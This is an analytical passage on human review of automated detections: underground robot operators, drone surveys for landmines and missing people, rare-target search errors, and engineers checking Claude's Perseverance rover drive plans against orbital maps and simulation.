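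Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tried to make each review faster. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) write in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* that reviewing a report took about 90 seconds with the team's old interface. The operator had to click through several screens, open a separate program to check the object's position on a map, and type any correction as three coordinates. The new interface was modelled on strategy video games and put the map and picture in one program. The operator could drag an object to its correct position and use keyboard shortcuts, and a review took about 15 seconds.

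CoSTAR used the time it saved to have the operator check more reports. It lowered the detection threshold so that the robots could report objects they would previously have left out, and the operator could check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. For example, sixty reports at 15 seconds each take 15 minutes, the same as ten reports at 90 seconds each.

Operators had spent much of the old 90 seconds clicking and typing, so shortening the review may not have made their judgement worse. But a smaller share of the extra reports would have been of real objects. Kaufmann and colleagues measured how long operators spent on different parts of the interface. They did not measure how many false alarms operators caught or how many real objects they rejected, so their results show that a team can make reviews much quicker, but not how many more objects it finds as a result.

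### Directing the robots while checking their detections

After the contest, Robinson and colleagues tested what happened when CSIRO's operators had less to do. They ran twelve 30-minute missions at a CSIRO site in Brisbane, most with three robots. Two expert operators took part, each with experience of about 100 runs. The researchers changed the course and moved the 16 objects each day.

Each operator completed two missions a day. In one, the operator could direct the robots by driving them, setting destinations or marking areas to search first. In the other, the robots explored by themselves and the operator could not intervene. In both missions, operators checked and submitted the robots' detections.

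The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator directed the robots and 81 when the operator did not. The lists for individual missions add up to 79, not 81, probably because the published total includes two objects registered after time ran out.

| Course and operator | Objects found with directing | Objects found without directing |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
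| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |

Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on the second course. The robots exploring alone struggled at a narrow gap and left much of the area beyond it unsearched, whereas in the other mission the operator guided them past it. In three of the six pairs, both missions found the same number of objects. Directing the robots seems to have helped mainly when they met something they couldn't handle.

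But operators took longer to deal with detections while they were directing robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at an object after a robot detected it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they were not directing. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. This roughly doubled the total time between detection and submission.

On the first course, for example, operator 1 reported the mannequin "survivor" six minutes later when directing the robots than when not directing them, even though a robot had detected it over three minutes sooner. In the mission with directing, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the report until ten minutes later and submitted it at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In the next mission, without directing, a robot took more than four minutes to detect the mannequin, and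 the operator submitted the report at 7 minutes 44 seconds.

Divided attention is a likely cause. Operators rated directing the robots as more mentally demanding and effortful, and felt more time pressure. One operator said that with a joystick in hand "you can't do anything else", but driving robots by hand took only about two minutes per mission on average, so planning routes and watching for trouble probably took up more of the operators' attention.

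But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The mission with directing always came first, and the second used the same course with the objects in the same places, so the operator had already seen many of them and could recognise them faster. Operators who were not directing also couldn't correct a wrong label or position, so they had less to do between looking at a report and submitting it. The 35-second difference in the wait for a first look is therefore better evidence of divided attention than the 70-second difference in the time from first look to submission. The team also hadn't told its operators to minimise either delay.

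Robinson and colleagues suggest giving operators fewer robots or fewer other tasks so that they can respond sooner. Whether this is worth exploring less depends on the mission. If a survivor is bleeding, a six-minute delay could be worse than leaving part of a tunnel unexplored. But checking reports quickly won't help find anyone in a maze of tunnels if the robot is stuck at the entrance.

Operators confirmed detections in both kinds of mission, so the nine extra objects do not measure the value of the human check. To measure that, the researchers would have needed missions in which software submitted detections without review. They considered operator confirmation essential because the detectors raised so many false alarms. That view is plausible when submissions are limited, but the experiment did not test it.

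MARBLE's early experience is some evidence that a check was needed. Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021) write in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* that the team originally designed a rigid process for passing reports from the robots to DARPA. At the first competition round, in 2019, the operator noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. By the final, the operator could correct both before submitting a report.

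Robinson and colleagues also report fewer safety problems, such as a robot falling or catching on a fence, with directing (two against three). Five events can't be split more evenly, so this is no evidence that directing made the robots safer. Safety staff with an emergency stop also followed every robot, and one operator admitted to leaving worrying about safety to them.

### Learning to trust the robots by watching them

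CSIRO had been reducing its operators' role for years. In *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021) report that robots exploring by themselves did better than robots following destinations set by hand. The team therefore put more effort into autonomy, but its operators still found it hard to leave the robots alone.

In an earlier cave run, this reluctance led to damaged robots. An operator told Robinson and colleagues that the operators had lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy and had taken manual control, which caused robots to roll over. The Patriot crews had made the opposite mistake of trusting their software too much.

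Both operators came to trust the robots more by watching missions in which they could not intervene. They had expected some of the robots' routes to waste time, but saw the robots cover the ground anyway. "It really doesn't take a lot of intervening by me," one said. Both expected to intervene less in future and recommended that new operators watch such missions as part of their training.

This is promising, but it comes from interviews with two people who had worked on the system for at least two years. The study did not test whether they later intervened less, or whether intervening less improved their results. The sonar and drone experiments showed that trust and reliance can differ.

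The operators also gained trust in how the robots explored, not in how they classified objects. A robot that navigates a cave well can still mistake a white wall for a vent, so good navigation is not a good reason for an operator to check its detections less closely. Robinson and colleagues saw no sign of complacency, but they did not plant false detections or measure how many errors the operators caught.

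Watching the robots was most useful when it also revealed their weaknesses. After the mission in which the robots found only seven objects, the operator said that the narrow gaps had needed human input. Another mission showed that large open areas outdoors could draw the robots away from unexplored parts of the course. An operator who has seen the robots both succeed and fail can learn when to step in, which is close to the training Hawley wanted for Patriot crews.

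Even watching the robots took the operator's attention away from checking what they had found. After the last mission, in which the robots found all 16 objects by themselves, the operator admitted to leaving a few submissions until near the end after being "distracted by robots doing cool things".

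## Drone searches for landmines and missing people

Drone teams search for landmines and lost hikers in much the same way. A camera records thousands of images, software marks those that may show a target, and a person reviews the marked images. The reviewer may have thousands to check, perhaps none of which shows a target, whereas Team MARBLE's operator had 21 camera reports to check during an hour-long underground mission.

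### From a drone flight to a decision about the land

More than 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine are contaminated, according to figures from the state demining platform cited in Reuters' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines*. The military cleared 1,347 hectares (about 13.5 square kilometres) in September (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September*). At that rate, clearing the whole area would take about 800 years.

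Most land surveyed for mines probably doesn't need clearing. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* reports that the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid found suspected or confirmed contamination in less than 5% of the areas it surveyed. Identifying uncontaminated land is therefore at least as useful as clearing the rest.

The HALO Trust, the world's largest mine-clearance charity, starts by asking residents where accidents have happened and which places they avoid. Drones then take thousands of pictures, which software stitches into a map. Ordinary colour cameras are useful in Ukraine because many of the mines lie on the surface. An analyst needs three to five days to search the imagery of an average minefield, according to HALO Trust's *Using technology to eradicate the dangers of landmines* (2025), and HALO wants AI to cut this to hours. Its head of research, Matthew Abercrombie,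 told Sandboxx News for *Ukraine is the world's largest minefield* that image analysis had become the bottleneck.

Geo Week News' *How Drones and AI Are Helping Clear 36,000 Landmines in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ground teams then use sensors to confirm the suspected locations before clearing the mines by hand or with remote-controlled machines. One such machine, which sifts soil while its operator stands behind a shield, can raise a deminer's daily output from 1.9 to 200 square metres, according to HALO Trust's *In Ukraine, technology is making demining faster and safer* (2025). A false alarm wastes much less time where a machine like this can work than where someone has to kneel over the spot.

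Land without any marks is a harder problem, because someone may declare it safe. UNDP's *Innovative technologies could rid Ukraine of landmines in 10 years*, about trials of survey tools in 2023, envisaged returning fields to farmers quickly if the tools detected no mines. But buried mines don't show up in colour camera images, so an analyst looking at the same image can't see them either.

Suppose one field in 20 contains mines, and a drone survey with analyst review reveals 80% of the mined fields. A field where the survey found nothing still has about a 1% chance of containing mines, so releasing 1,000 such fields would send farmers into about ten minefields. In Ukraine, according to Mine Action Review, operators can cancel the suspicion on a piece of land without clearing it only if there is no history of evidence of anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions. International operators find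 the rule too restrictive, and it keeps some safe farmland out of use.

### What "70% accuracy" could mean

In January 2025, CISR's *Drones and Tech Revolutionizing Landmine Clearance* said that AI was still less accurate than people at finding explosives in the HALO Trust's images. In April 2026, Reuters reported that HALO's systems had reached around 70% accuracy. Reuters did not define the figure, and HALO's announcement a month earlier, *As technology transforms warfare, HALO deploys AI*, gives no accuracy figure.

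The 70% figure could mean that the software marks 70% of the visible mines. It would then miss 30%, and an analyst who looks only at the marks would never see those mines. The figure could also mean that 70% of the marks are correct, in which case three in ten are false alarms and the number of missed mines is unknown. It is unlikely to be the share of all images labeled correctly, because when nearly every image is empty, a program that marks nothing would score far above 70%.

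Detection accuracy also depends on where the test images came from. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) tested 35 detector configurations on pictures of replica surface mines. On pictures similar to the training data, the best detector had a mean average precision of 0.908. On pictures from another country, a different detector scored highest, at 0.799, and it found only 67.5% of the mines. The same paper cites an earlier detector whose accuracy fell from 99.3% to 71.5% when researchers withheld the test scenes completely from training.

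The labels used to score a detector can also be wrong. After the SULAND team corrected missing and misplaced labels in the original dataset, scores for one family of detectors rose by 15 to 20 percentage points on familiar scenes. HALO's 70% could therefore come from a mediocre detector tested on easy pictures or a good one tested on hard pictures with imperfect labels.

*AI supports specialists in battlefields by detecting landmines and other unexploded ordnance* reports that software from Safe Pro Group found 87% of the munitions scattered across a Hungarian test range. The software can process an image in about half a second, while a person takes three minutes. But 87% is a detection rate, so a demining team can't use it to estimate how many false alarms its analysts would have to review.

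### Nine reviews or four thousand

Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci (2026) counted those reviews in *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection*. They used an image from a hyperspectral camera, which records light at hundreds of wavelengths for every pixel and can help distinguish plastic from a leaf of the same colour. The image covered about a tenth of a hectare and contained seven PFM-1 mines, small plastic devices about 12 centimetres long. Only 248 of its 5.9 million pixels showed a mine.

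Each detector started with a reference spectrum of a PFM-1 mine, measured by an instrument on the ground. The detector scored every pixel for similarity to that spectrum and proposed the six highest-scoring places. A simulated reviewer, who knew where the mines were, confirmed or rejected each one. The detector then replaced its reference with the average spectrum of the confirmed mines, scored the image again and proposed six new places.

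The spectral angle mapper (SAM) compares the shape of a pixel's spectrum with that of the reference spectrum. The researchers ran it both in its ordinary form and after subtracting the scene's average spectrum. The other three detectors also account for how the background varies, so common differences in soil and grass count for less.

| Detector | Reviews to find five mines | Reviews to find all seven | ROC-AUC at the start | Average precision at the start |
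|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive coherence estimator | 7 | 9 | 0.997 | 0.149 |
| Constrained energy minimisation | 17 | 22 | 0.995 | 0.214 |
| Matched filter | 27 | 38 | 0.994 | 0.039 |
| SAM, ordinary | 9 | 2,897 | 0.718 | 0.128 |
| SAM, mean subtracted | 136 | 4,558 | 0.618 | 0.008 |

ROC-AUC, a common benchmark score, is the chance that a randomly chosen mine pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen background pixel. The matched filter's ROC-AUC of 0.994 is close to the maximum of 1, but for each mine pixel, an average of about 35,000 of the 5.9 million background pixels still score higher.

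Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which is closer to what a reviewer sees. Ordinary SAM scored well above the matched filter on this measure, but needed 76 times as many reviews to find every mine. Six of the seven mines appeared within the first 36 reviews of SAM's ranking, but finding the last one took another 2,861. Because average precision is averaged over mine pixels, it can hide one badly ranked mine that a farmer could still step on.

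At 20 seconds per review, an analyst would need three minutes for nine reviews and 16 hours for 2,897. With time for only 36 reviews, the analyst would find all seven mines using either of the top two detectors, six using the matched filter or ordinary SAM, and two using the other version of SAM.

A real analyst would do worse than the simulated one, who made no mistakes and stopped once all seven mines were found. In a real minefield, nobody knows how many mines there are, and a rule such as "stop after twelve reviews without a mine" would have ended the matched filter's search just before it found its first mine. The system also never proposes a reviewed location again, so an analyst who wrongly rejected a mine would get no second chance to identify it.

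Confirmations can make a detector worse. Using them to update the reference spectrum roughly doubled the average precision of the adaptive coherence estimator, to 0.314, but cut that of ordinary SAM from 0.128 to 0.010. The study covered only one scene with seven mines, so it can't establish which detector is best elsewhere. It does make a good case for Lekhak and colleagues' proposal that demining studies report how many places someone must inspect before finding each mine.

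### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old American hiker, disappeared on a trail in southern Nara, Japan, on 10 April 2023. Over about three weeks, drone teams collected 128 photographs and 243 videos. Manzini and Murphy tried to help by running two kinds of software on 18,759 still images drawn from this material (*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, 2023).

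One program looked for pixels with unusual colours. It found some in almost every image, so the researchers kept only the 5,234 images with one to four sizeable clusters of these pixels. People reviewed all 5,234 and passed none to the search team.

The other program was a neural network trained to find people in HERIDAL, a set of aerial pictures from mountain search exercises. The researchers ran an early version in a hurry, which flagged 1,522 images, and later a better-trained one, which flagged 1,377. People reviewed all of these images and passed four to the searchers. None produced a useful lead, and Wu-Murad was still missing when the paper appeared.

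Under a scoring method designed for search and rescue, the later version found 91% of the people in HERIDAL's test pictures, and 83% of its marks were correct. Its average precision did not differ significantly from the best published result. In Japan, it often marked branches and rocks as people and failed to mark members of the search team.

Nobody knows whether Wu-Murad was in any of the images, so the search can't show whether the software or the reviewers missed her. The search team members provide a better test because they were certainly in the images. A detector that overlooks a searcher standing in view will probably also overlook a person lying under a tree.

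Manzini and Murphy blame the training pictures for part of the failure. People in the standard datasets often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open and hold drone controllers, while missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter. In some datasets, backpacks and clothing count as false alarms, though a searcher would want to know about both.

### Detectors in new places

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured how a detector's false alarm rate changes at new locations. They trained YOLO11n, a widely used small detector, on HERIDAL images from some locations, then set its detection threshold at another location, aiming to allow one false alarm for every two images. At 15 new locations, the detector raised 1.7 times as many false alarms as intended in one run and 3.4 times as many in another. A reviewer who had planned for the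 expected number would quickly fall behind.

In the first of those runs, the detector found 44.9% of the people. The share rose to 53.7% when the researchers had a larger model on the ground re-score the detector's 16 best candidates from each image. False alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per image, though that change could be due to chance. The second check was another AI model, so the gain doesn't measure what a human reviewer would add. The 16-candidate limit also left some people out of the second check, since 81% of people appeared among the detector's candidates but only 71% were in the top 16.

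Even at 0.64 false alarms per image, a drone taking two images a second would produce about 77 false alarms a minute, which is a lot for a person to review. Many would be the same rock in successive images, so merging repeated detections, as the underground robots did, would leave fewer to check.

The researchers also filmed volunteers from a drone. At 117 metres, the best arrangement of YOLO11n ranked a person walking in red among its top 16 candidates in 92% of images. Searches are most likely to be looking for someone who is keeping still. A still person in earth-coloured clothes, filmed from 60 metres or higher, ranked among the top 16 in at most 7.5% of images. In a bright vest, the same person did so in up to 100% of images at 90 metres, but in no more than a third at 117 metres. These figures come from a few short clips at one site.

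A thermal camera might do better. Venkat and Anjali describe a system by Schedl and colleagues that combines thermal images taken along a flight path, which blurs the leaves and keeps warm bodies visible. It found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, with one false alert. The drone flew at about one metre a second and covered only about six hectares in eight flights, so a team would have to know roughly where to look.

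### How well people find people from above

Human reviewers struggle with the same conditions. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) showed online workers more than 5,000 aerial pictures, taken from 10 to 90 metres away, of people partly hidden by trees or other objects. The workers moved a magnifying glass over each picture and placed it on the person. They were less accurate at greater distances and when less of the person was visible.

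The speed of human review was also a limit. The researchers estimate that someone watching from 30 metres would need 18 seconds to search 2,500 square metres. At 18 seconds per image, one person would need 94 hours to view all 18,759 images from Japan. The two programs called for just over 8,100 reviews in total, which would still take 41 hours.

But every picture in this experiment contained a person, and the workers knew it, so they had a reason to keep looking until they found someone. A reviewer in a real search usually has to decide that a picture is empty and move on.

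### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They also gave up on empty pictures sooner when tools were rare.

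Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. When they let participants correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. It still appeared in later experiments with more complicated pictures, even when people could correct themselves, so hasty key-pressing explains only part of the effect.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed just those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

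In drone searches, a poor detector can therefore make a reviewer less accurate as well as slower. Seven of the nine places that the adaptive coherence estimator proposed were mines. With ordinary SAM, only one in about 400 was, so a real analyst would have had far more places to check and would probably have been worse at recognising a mine.

Airports use a remedy called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. A drone team could do the same with pictures of mines or people. In the chemical plant, planted errors made the operator's catch rate look better than it usually was. A drone team would use the tests to improve its catch rate, so they would need to continue throughout the work.

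Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 images, ten of which show a target. Adding 100 test images that each show a target would raise the prevalence to 10%. If the miss rates from the luggage experiment applied, the reviewer would then find between eight and nine of the ten real targets instead of seven, while reviewing a tenth more images. Raising the prevalence to 50% would take 980 test images. The reviewer would find about one more real target, but would have to review nearly twice as many images as in the original set.

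Short practice sessions may reduce the problem with fewer resources. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from people becoming less willing to report a target, with little loss in their ability to recognise one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit carried over into periods when targets were rare. A search team could run such sessions during breaks in a shift.

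Both methods depend on realistic test images. A reviewer who practises on images of people in bright vests may learn to spot the vests rather than the people. The software should also identify each test image as a test as soon as the reviewer has answered, so that nobody sends a rescue team in response to one.

### Alerts that expire and alerts that wait

The reviewer's delay also affects where the drones search if they are still in the air. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one operator supervises six drones looking for missing people. The operator has to approve every suspected target because detectors make many mistakes in the field.

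The system has two confidence thresholds. If the detector's confidence exceeds the higher one, the drone stops and waits for the operator's answer. If it exceeds only the lower one, the operator gets an alert that expires, while the drone looks at the object again from nearby. If the detector's confidence then exceeds the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits. Otherwise, the drone discards the detection and flies on.

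A weak alert that expires unseen has the same result as a rejection, so an overworked operator misses more people. A strong alert can't expire, but it delays a drone that could be searching. If each of the six drones stops once every five minutes, stopped drones begin to queue once the operator takes more than 50 seconds per alert. Raising the higher threshold would keep more drones moving but turn some strong alerts into weak ones.

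Operators could change both thresholds during a mission but rarely did. The researchers therefore built an advising agent, software that suggests up to three actions at a time, such as checking a particular alert, freeing a stuck drone or changing a threshold. They recorded people using the simulation, generated about 1,000 artificial missions by varying what those people had done, and trained a model on these missions to predict which actions would help. Operators can ignore the advice.

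Participants flew two 20-minute missions with the agent's advice and two without. With the advice, they found 20% more targets and the drones scanned 26% more of the area. They changed the search settings 6.75 times on average, compared with 2.25 without it. Their workload scores were almost the same, at 57.5 and 58.9.

The evidence that the drones searched a larger area is strong, but the evidence that they found more targets is weaker. For targets, the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only improvements, and the result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The number of targets found also grew slightly less than the area searched, so the gain probably came from keeping the drones moving. There was no sign that operators judged the alerts any better.

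The agent also influenced which alerts people looked at, because operators preferred to handle those it recommended. It broke ties in favour of detections with higher confidence, which is sensible when attention is scarce and confidence is a good guide. But a still person in earth-coloured clothes would probably produce a weak alert, if any, and that alert could easily expire near the bottom of the list.

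## Checking terrain before a rover drives

Engineers judge Martian terrain from pictures before each drive because the rover is usually the first thing to test the ground, and nobody can pull it out if it gets stuck. In December 2025, an AI model did much of this work for the first time.

### Two drives planned by Claude

NASA's car-sized Perseverance rover has been on Mars since February 2021. Planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) normally guide it by choosing waypoints, the places along its route where it starts a new set of instructions. They gave this task to Claude, an Anthropic AI model that can interpret images, for drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

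Claude used slope data and pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It then drew a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers reviewed the plans, ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, and sent them to Mars.

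Engineers had to approve the plan before the rover moved, so this was a human check. But they approved the route rather than each terrain label. If Claude had mistaken sand for bedrock somewhere off the route, they might never have noticed, though the error would have done no harm.

### Evidence that Claude lacked

Anthropic reports that the engineers needed to make only minor changes. Part of Claude's route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. On 10 December, the drivers also chose the first stretch themselves from the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*.

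The engineers who reviewed Claude's routes had the rover's pictures as well as orbital maps, so JPL's statement that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners may be true only of planning from orbit. The rover's pictures matter because orbital maps are coarse. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) gives the maps' typical resolution as 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel, so a rock half a metre wide spans two pixels at most. A reviewer with only those maps might have repeated any error Claude made in judging the ripples.

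The engineers' advantage probably shrinks farther along the route, because the rover's pictures show nearby ground best. In 2022, planners typically used fresh pictures to direct about the first 30 metres of a drive and left the rest to the rover's navigation software.

Neither JPL nor Anthropic gives an error rate for Claude's terrain labels, and two successful drives are weak evidence that the labels are accurate. A planner whose routes failed one time in three would still complete two in a row 44% of the time. The rover's software also steered around obstacles between waypoints, which could have hidden some of Claude's mistakes. A better test would be to have Claude label the ground along many past routes and compare its labels with what the rover's wheels encountered there.

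The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time. Drawing waypoints is tedious work that a model can take over. But if the engineers also spend less time comparing the route with the rover's pictures, they could miss the next corridor of sand ripples.

### What the simulation can test

JPL's simulation is a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover. Engineers use it every day to test whether commands are compatible with the rover's flight software, predict the rover's position and look for hazards. It can reveal, for example, a command that the rover could not carry out in its expected state, or a turn that would take it up a slope that is too steep according to the elevation data. These tests don't depend on Claude's reasoning, and they cover every waypoint equally thoroughly, whereas a tired reviewer may check the later ones less carefully.

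The simulation is a much less independent check on the terrain, because it needs a description of the terrain to calculate how the wheels will move. For example, in Artemis, an older program for simulating Mars rovers, a user enters a command, such as driving forward three feet, and the program calculates how the rover will move over a designated type of soil (AIwire, 2013). Researchers found that the simulated rovers behaved much like real ones. But the program can't detect a wrong choice of soil type, because the soil type is an input.

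Suppose Claude labels a patch of loose sand as bedrock and the reviewers agree. If the simulation uses that label, it will treat the sand as rock and the simulated rover will arrive safely. If it uses only the shape of the ground, the wrong label won't affect it, but it still won't include the sand. Either way, all 500,000 variables could look normal, and adding more would not help because they would all describe a drive over the wrong terrain.

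A simulation can get the physics wrong even when the terrain label is right. Universe Today's *This Could Prevent Rovers From Getting Stuck In Sand Or Dust* reports that researchers' simulations of VIPER, a lunar rover, did not match tests on Earth. Testers can lighten a rover to imitate weaker gravity, but Earth's gravity still pulls on the soil beneath it at full strength. The researchers concluded that such tests overstate how well a rover will drive on loose ground on the Moon. The simulation helped expose this flaw in the physical tests, but an engineer who had adjusted the simulation to match those tests would have copied the flaw.

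Wheel slip provides evidence about the ground that does not depend on how it was classified. If the wheels slip more than expected, the rover can stop, even on ground labelled safe. Setting the slip limit involves the same trade-off as setting a detection threshold. A higher limit means fewer needless stops, but it also lets the rover go further into a real sand trap before stopping. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that the team increased Perseverance's tilt and slip tolerances so that it could cross steep, fractured slopes on the rim of Jezero Crater.

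### A crust over soft sand

People misjudge ground too. Human planners chose the routes for Spirit, a NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2004 and got permanently stuck in sand in 2009. Its wheels had broken through a crust into soft sand, according to IFLScience's *NASA Has Made a Sizable Error in Lunar and Martian Physics*. The planners presumably thought the ground was safe enough to cross, an understandable mistake because a picture of a crust does not show what lies beneath it. For the same reason, the sharper pictures that helped the engineers who reviewed Claude's route probably would not have saved Spirit.

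Newer terrain software still relies heavily on appearance. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model a written description of ground that a rover can cross. The model scores every pixel of a camera image against the description, and the system converts the scores into speeds for planning a path. The researchers reason that ground that looks like loose sand probably behaves like loose sand. This assumption is sensible for most terrain but fails when firm-looking ground hides something soft.

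*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model that learns from pictures Perseverance took of the ground ahead, matched with how the rover's suspension responded when it drove over that ground. Nobody has to label the terrain, so a planner's wrong label can't become a training error. But Perseverance drove only where its planners and navigation software allowed, so the training data probably contain few examples of the worst ground, where a wrong prediction would do the most damage.

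### Driving with a 20-minute delay

Mars was about 362 million kilometres away when Perseverance made the Claude-planned drives, so a signal took about 20 minutes each way. If an engineer saw danger in a picture from the rover, an order to stop would arrive about 40 minutes after the picture was sent. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, the rover could have travelled about 100 metres by then. In practice the wait is longer, because the rover generally has to stop to communicate. Engineers therefore make their decisions before a drive and leave the rover to make its own on the way.

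Between waypoints, the rover uses AutoNav, software that photographs the terrain during the drive, builds a 3D map and picks a path around hazards. Nobody confirms AutoNav's classifications before the rover acts on them. *Perseverance Mars Rover Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces NASA's announcement that the rover had covered 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, more than 90% of it with AutoNav. According to NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the rover also compared different paths from moment to moment during its 10 December drive.

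AutoNav assesses only the shape of the ground. Rankin and colleagues explain that planners must therefore mark potential sand traps and anything else the rover should avoid, such as sample tubes. The planners draw keep-out zones around these places, and keep-in zones that AutoNav may not leave. AutoNav thus works within a classification people have already made, whereas in a human check people review the machine's classification.

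During a campaign in March and April 2022, Perseverance drove just over five kilometres in 31 Martian days under this arrangement, and its software planned 94.8% of the driving. Over the last three days it covered 699.9 metres while planners added waypoints without knowing where the previous day's drive had ended. The planners had worried about a few sand ripples near the route. AutoNav did not recognise any of them as sand, but it avoided some because parts were hidden from its cameras, and drove over others with very little slip.

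The keep-out zones also stopped the rover once. On the seventh day, its route led between two craters whose rims planners had marked as keep-out zones. The rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain as it drives, and after about 470 metres over three days the rover could no longer find a path that was sure to avoid both zones. It stopped after 14 metres that day, as the planners had expected. Stopping when in doubt works well on Mars because the rover usually loses only driving time, but waiting could be fatal for a Patriot crew facing a real missile.

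An analyst checks the rover again between drives, examining its data for faults, nearby hazards and unusual movement, and decides whether it can continue. In the 2022 campaign, the only "no-go" followed a software fault. When planners extended a route before the latest data had arrived, the analyst had to base the decision on data from an earlier drive.

It is unclear whether AI has planned more of Perseverance's drives in 2026. NASA called the two AI-planned drives in December "demonstrations", and its October announcement describes AutoNav driving between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". This suggests people still do most of the planning.

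### When the operator has seconds

A remote driver on Earth may have no time to compare maps or run a simulation. Suppose a robot's camera first shows a ditch from 10 metres away. At two metres a second, the robot will reach the ditch in five seconds. If the picture and the driver's command each take half a second to arrive, the driver has less than four seconds to recognise the ditch and brake.

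Whether the robot needs to brake depends on traversability, which is whether a given robot can cross a given patch of ground safely. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that traversability depends on the robot as well as the ground. A gap that stops a wheeled robot may be easy for a legged one. Traversability also depends on how much risk the mission can accept.

Feng and colleagues argue that a remotely driven robot needs a broader measure, which they call "tele-traversability". Ground is tele-traversable if the robot can physically cross it and the operator finds the crossing acceptable, given what the screen shows and how much risk the operator will take.

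An operator and a robot's software can disagree about terrain because they have different evidence. Software that judges ground by its shape may classify a bush as an obstacle, while an operator can see that the robot could push through it. But the robot's sensors may detect the first vibrations of a slipping wheel, which the operator can't feel through a video link. The robot could also measure its clearance in a narrow passage while the operator struggles to judge the width from a delayed picture, so that passage would suit autonomous driving better than remote driving.

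How much a disagreement matters depends on who has control. Feng and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, though real systems often mix them.

| Arrangement | Who drives | How the robot's terrain assessment is used |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The operator | It adds warnings to the operator's display |
| Safeguarded | The operator | It blocks commands that look dangerous |
| Shared control | Both: the operator gives a direction and the robot handles the steering | It changes the path the robot takes |
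| Supervised autonomy | The robot | It guides the robot's planning, and the operator steps in when necessary |

In the safeguarded arrangement, the machine checks the operator's commands and can block them. A false alarm about a bush could leave the robot stuck in front of it, unless the designers let the operator override the block. With supervised autonomy, the operator has to notice that a robot has stopped for no good reason before rescuing it, as CSIRO's operator did at a narrow gap underground.

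Feng and colleagues also describe how operators misjudge terrain. An operator switching between a map and a camera may not combine the two, and a busy operator tends to focus on the most obvious cue. Operators can also look at a hazard without recognising it. Trust may vary by function, so that an operator trusts the robot's map but not its choice of path. Feng and colleagues drew these points from earlier research and ran no experiment, so they did not measure how often robots and remote drivers disagree about real ground or which of them is usually right.

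They do propose six measures for future studies. One compares the limits at which the person and the robot stop accepting ground:

alignment = 1 − |operator's limit − robot's limit| ÷ range of the scale

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the robot accepts slopes of up to 25 degrees, the operator accepts up to 15, and the scale covers 30 degrees. Their alignment is 1 − 10/30, or about 0.67. If the operator starts accepting 25-degree slopes, alignment rises to 1. But if the robot slides at 20 degrees, the operator's old limit was safer.

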